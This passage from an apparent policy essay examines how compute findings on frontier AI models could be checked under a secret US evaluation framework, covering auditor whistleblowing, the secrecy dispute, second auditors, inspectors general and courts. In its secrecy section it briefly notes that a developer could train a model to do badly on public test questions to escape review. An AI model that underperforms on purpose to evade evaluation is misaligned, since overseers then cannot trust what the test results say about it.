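The Act doesn't cover journalists, and it doesn't expressly rule out a lawsuit for breach of contract. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff employed by developers, not outside auditors. Courts are often unwilling to enforce an agreement that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but an auditor shouldn't have to rely on that, so the audit contract should name the officials she may contact.

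A government inspector has less freedom to speak publicly. Federal whistleblower law protects public disclosures unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids disclosing it, and the Trade Secrets Act probably counts as such a statute. She can still take the evidence to her agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can investigate and report to Congress, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' complaints.

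If the evidence is classified, a verifier must send it through an approved channel to someone cleared to receive it. For intelligence matters, a 1998 law lets employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back. It reached Congress weeks late, after public pressure.

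Contractors may now find it harder to speak to Congress privately. On 20 November, President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, according to the law firm Crowell. If a committee asked a contractor's auditor about a suspicious training run, the White House would learn of the request, and officials could withdraw the auditor's clearance in response.

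None of these routes allows the auditor to warn the public. The developer can sue her for publishing its logs and ask a judge to stop her, and she can go to prison for publishing classified intelligence. Even saying that the declaration is false might break a nondisclosure agreement that covers the audit's results, although it reveals nothing about how the developer trains its models.

American securities law has a better arrangement for financial auditors. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers won't correct must report it to the board, which has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission itself within another business day, whether or not it resigns. An AI law could copy this and also let the verifier publicly withdraw her finding without giving reasons.

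### The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409

The federal government has been assessing frontier models in secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites an official who said the assessment framework was ready by the August deadline, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials reviewed it on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies.

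Little is known about its contents beyond the subjects the order required it to cover. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the testing programme excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, with no published criteria for choosing them. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) adds that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

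Administration officials also reportedly told the government's own public evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June. Budd (2026) pointed out that the center had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American companies avoid them. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

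The secrecy would matter less if the process were clearly voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export order against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration agreed. Neither event proves that officials would punish a company for refusing, but a developer would be unwise to assume they wouldn't.

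### The dispute over secrecy

Officials have said little about why the framework must be secret. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios argued only that the White House has no duty to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has argued for flexibility, saying in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. That is a reason to revise rules often, but the government could still publish each revision.

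Cairncross gave a stronger security argument at another conference. CyberScoop reported him as saying that the United States was "buying time" to secure its systems and keep the technology from its adversaries. A detailed test report could show those adversaries which attacks a model performs well and which defences fail. If the test questions were public, a developer could also train its model to do badly on them and escape review.

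Most critics accept secrecy of that kind. De Mooy would keep technical findings classified. The 28 organisations that wrote to President Trump on 9 September, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential. They wanted the standards, requirements and structure published, partly because a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies keep out smaller rivals. Their strongest point is that officials can keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules for using the answers.

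De Mooy's demands are the most detailed:

- published categories of capability that bring a model under review
- a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power
- one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons
- an appeal to a different government authority
- yearly public statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided

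She notes that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. That precedent suits compute particularly well, because knowing a FLOP threshold doesn't help an attacker break into a computer.

The deadline is harder to get right. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a separate proposal under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluator didn't finish in time. The requirement would then depend on the evaluator having enough staff to meet the deadline. A compute check that misses its deadline should therefore be reported as "not established", never "below the threshold", and a regulator would have to decide what to do next.

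Five Democratic senators asked for similar information in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, including whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could rebut a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

A lawsuit may force some disclosure. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's complete text on 7 August. On 1 September, the group asked a court to order five agencies and White House offices to process the request faster (Protect Democracy, 2026). If the framework really is unclassified, those bodies can't use the exemption for classified records, but they may argue that it contains companies' confidential information or internal deliberations.

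A Semafor columnist criticised the secrecy around tests of frontier models, noting that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but suspected that officials hadn't yet worked out how to do the tests. If he is right, the secrecy hides the tests' weakness, which is the public's main reason to want them examined. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that outsiders can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

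### Second auditors, inspectors general, courts and delays

A second auditor with a security clearance could find mistakes even if nothing were published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

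To check a compute finding, such a centre could repeat the calculation from the original logs, and it would probably notice if the first team had used the wrong peak speed for the chips. But the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, sponsors several of these centres, so while they would be independent of the developer, they would be less independent of the officials whose work they were checking. The second auditor should also choose its own log samples, because two teams that read the same falsified file will agree with each other.

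An inspector general can read classified files, interview officials and report to Congress. De Mooy would require agencies to notify an inspector general or Congress whenever they miss a reporting deadline. An inspector general is better placed to discover that someone pressured a team to change its verdict than to judge whether 40% utilisation is plausible. No inspector general covers the White House offices that helped to design the framework. Inspectors general also lack job security. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

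Courts can examine secret evidence too, if someone brings a case. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before ordering the sale. A developer that officials wrongly placed above a threshold could cite *Ralls* if the decision deprived it of property. Challenging an export order would be harder, because the 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, though constitutional claims remain possible.

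In a criminal trial over a false declaration, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified documents with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. In civil cases, the government can sometimes keep the evidence out altogether. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. Officials had refused to give them the accident report, saying that the aircraft carried secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave almost no details of the equipment.

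British courts can hold closed hearings in which a security-cleared "special advocate" represents the excluded party. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. If the evidence included a claim that 4,000 of a developer's chips were running a second job, the developer's advocate might be unable to ask the one engineer who knows the chips were broken.

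Court review is also unlikely to catch a mistaken finding that a developer stayed below the threshold. A developer will contest a finding that it crossed the threshold, but it has little reason to contest one in its favour, and outsiders can't see the evidence or easily show that the mistake harmed them. A regulator could look for such mistakes by sending a random share of favourable findings to the second auditor.

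Delayed publication helps with commercial secrets, because utilisation figures lose value as developers replace their chips and software. The verdict could come out immediately and the annex two years later, on a date fixed in the contract so that nobody has to decide to release it. Classified documents already carry a declassification date, but it is normally ten years away if officials can't set an earlier one, and by then a finding about one training run would be mainly of historical interest.
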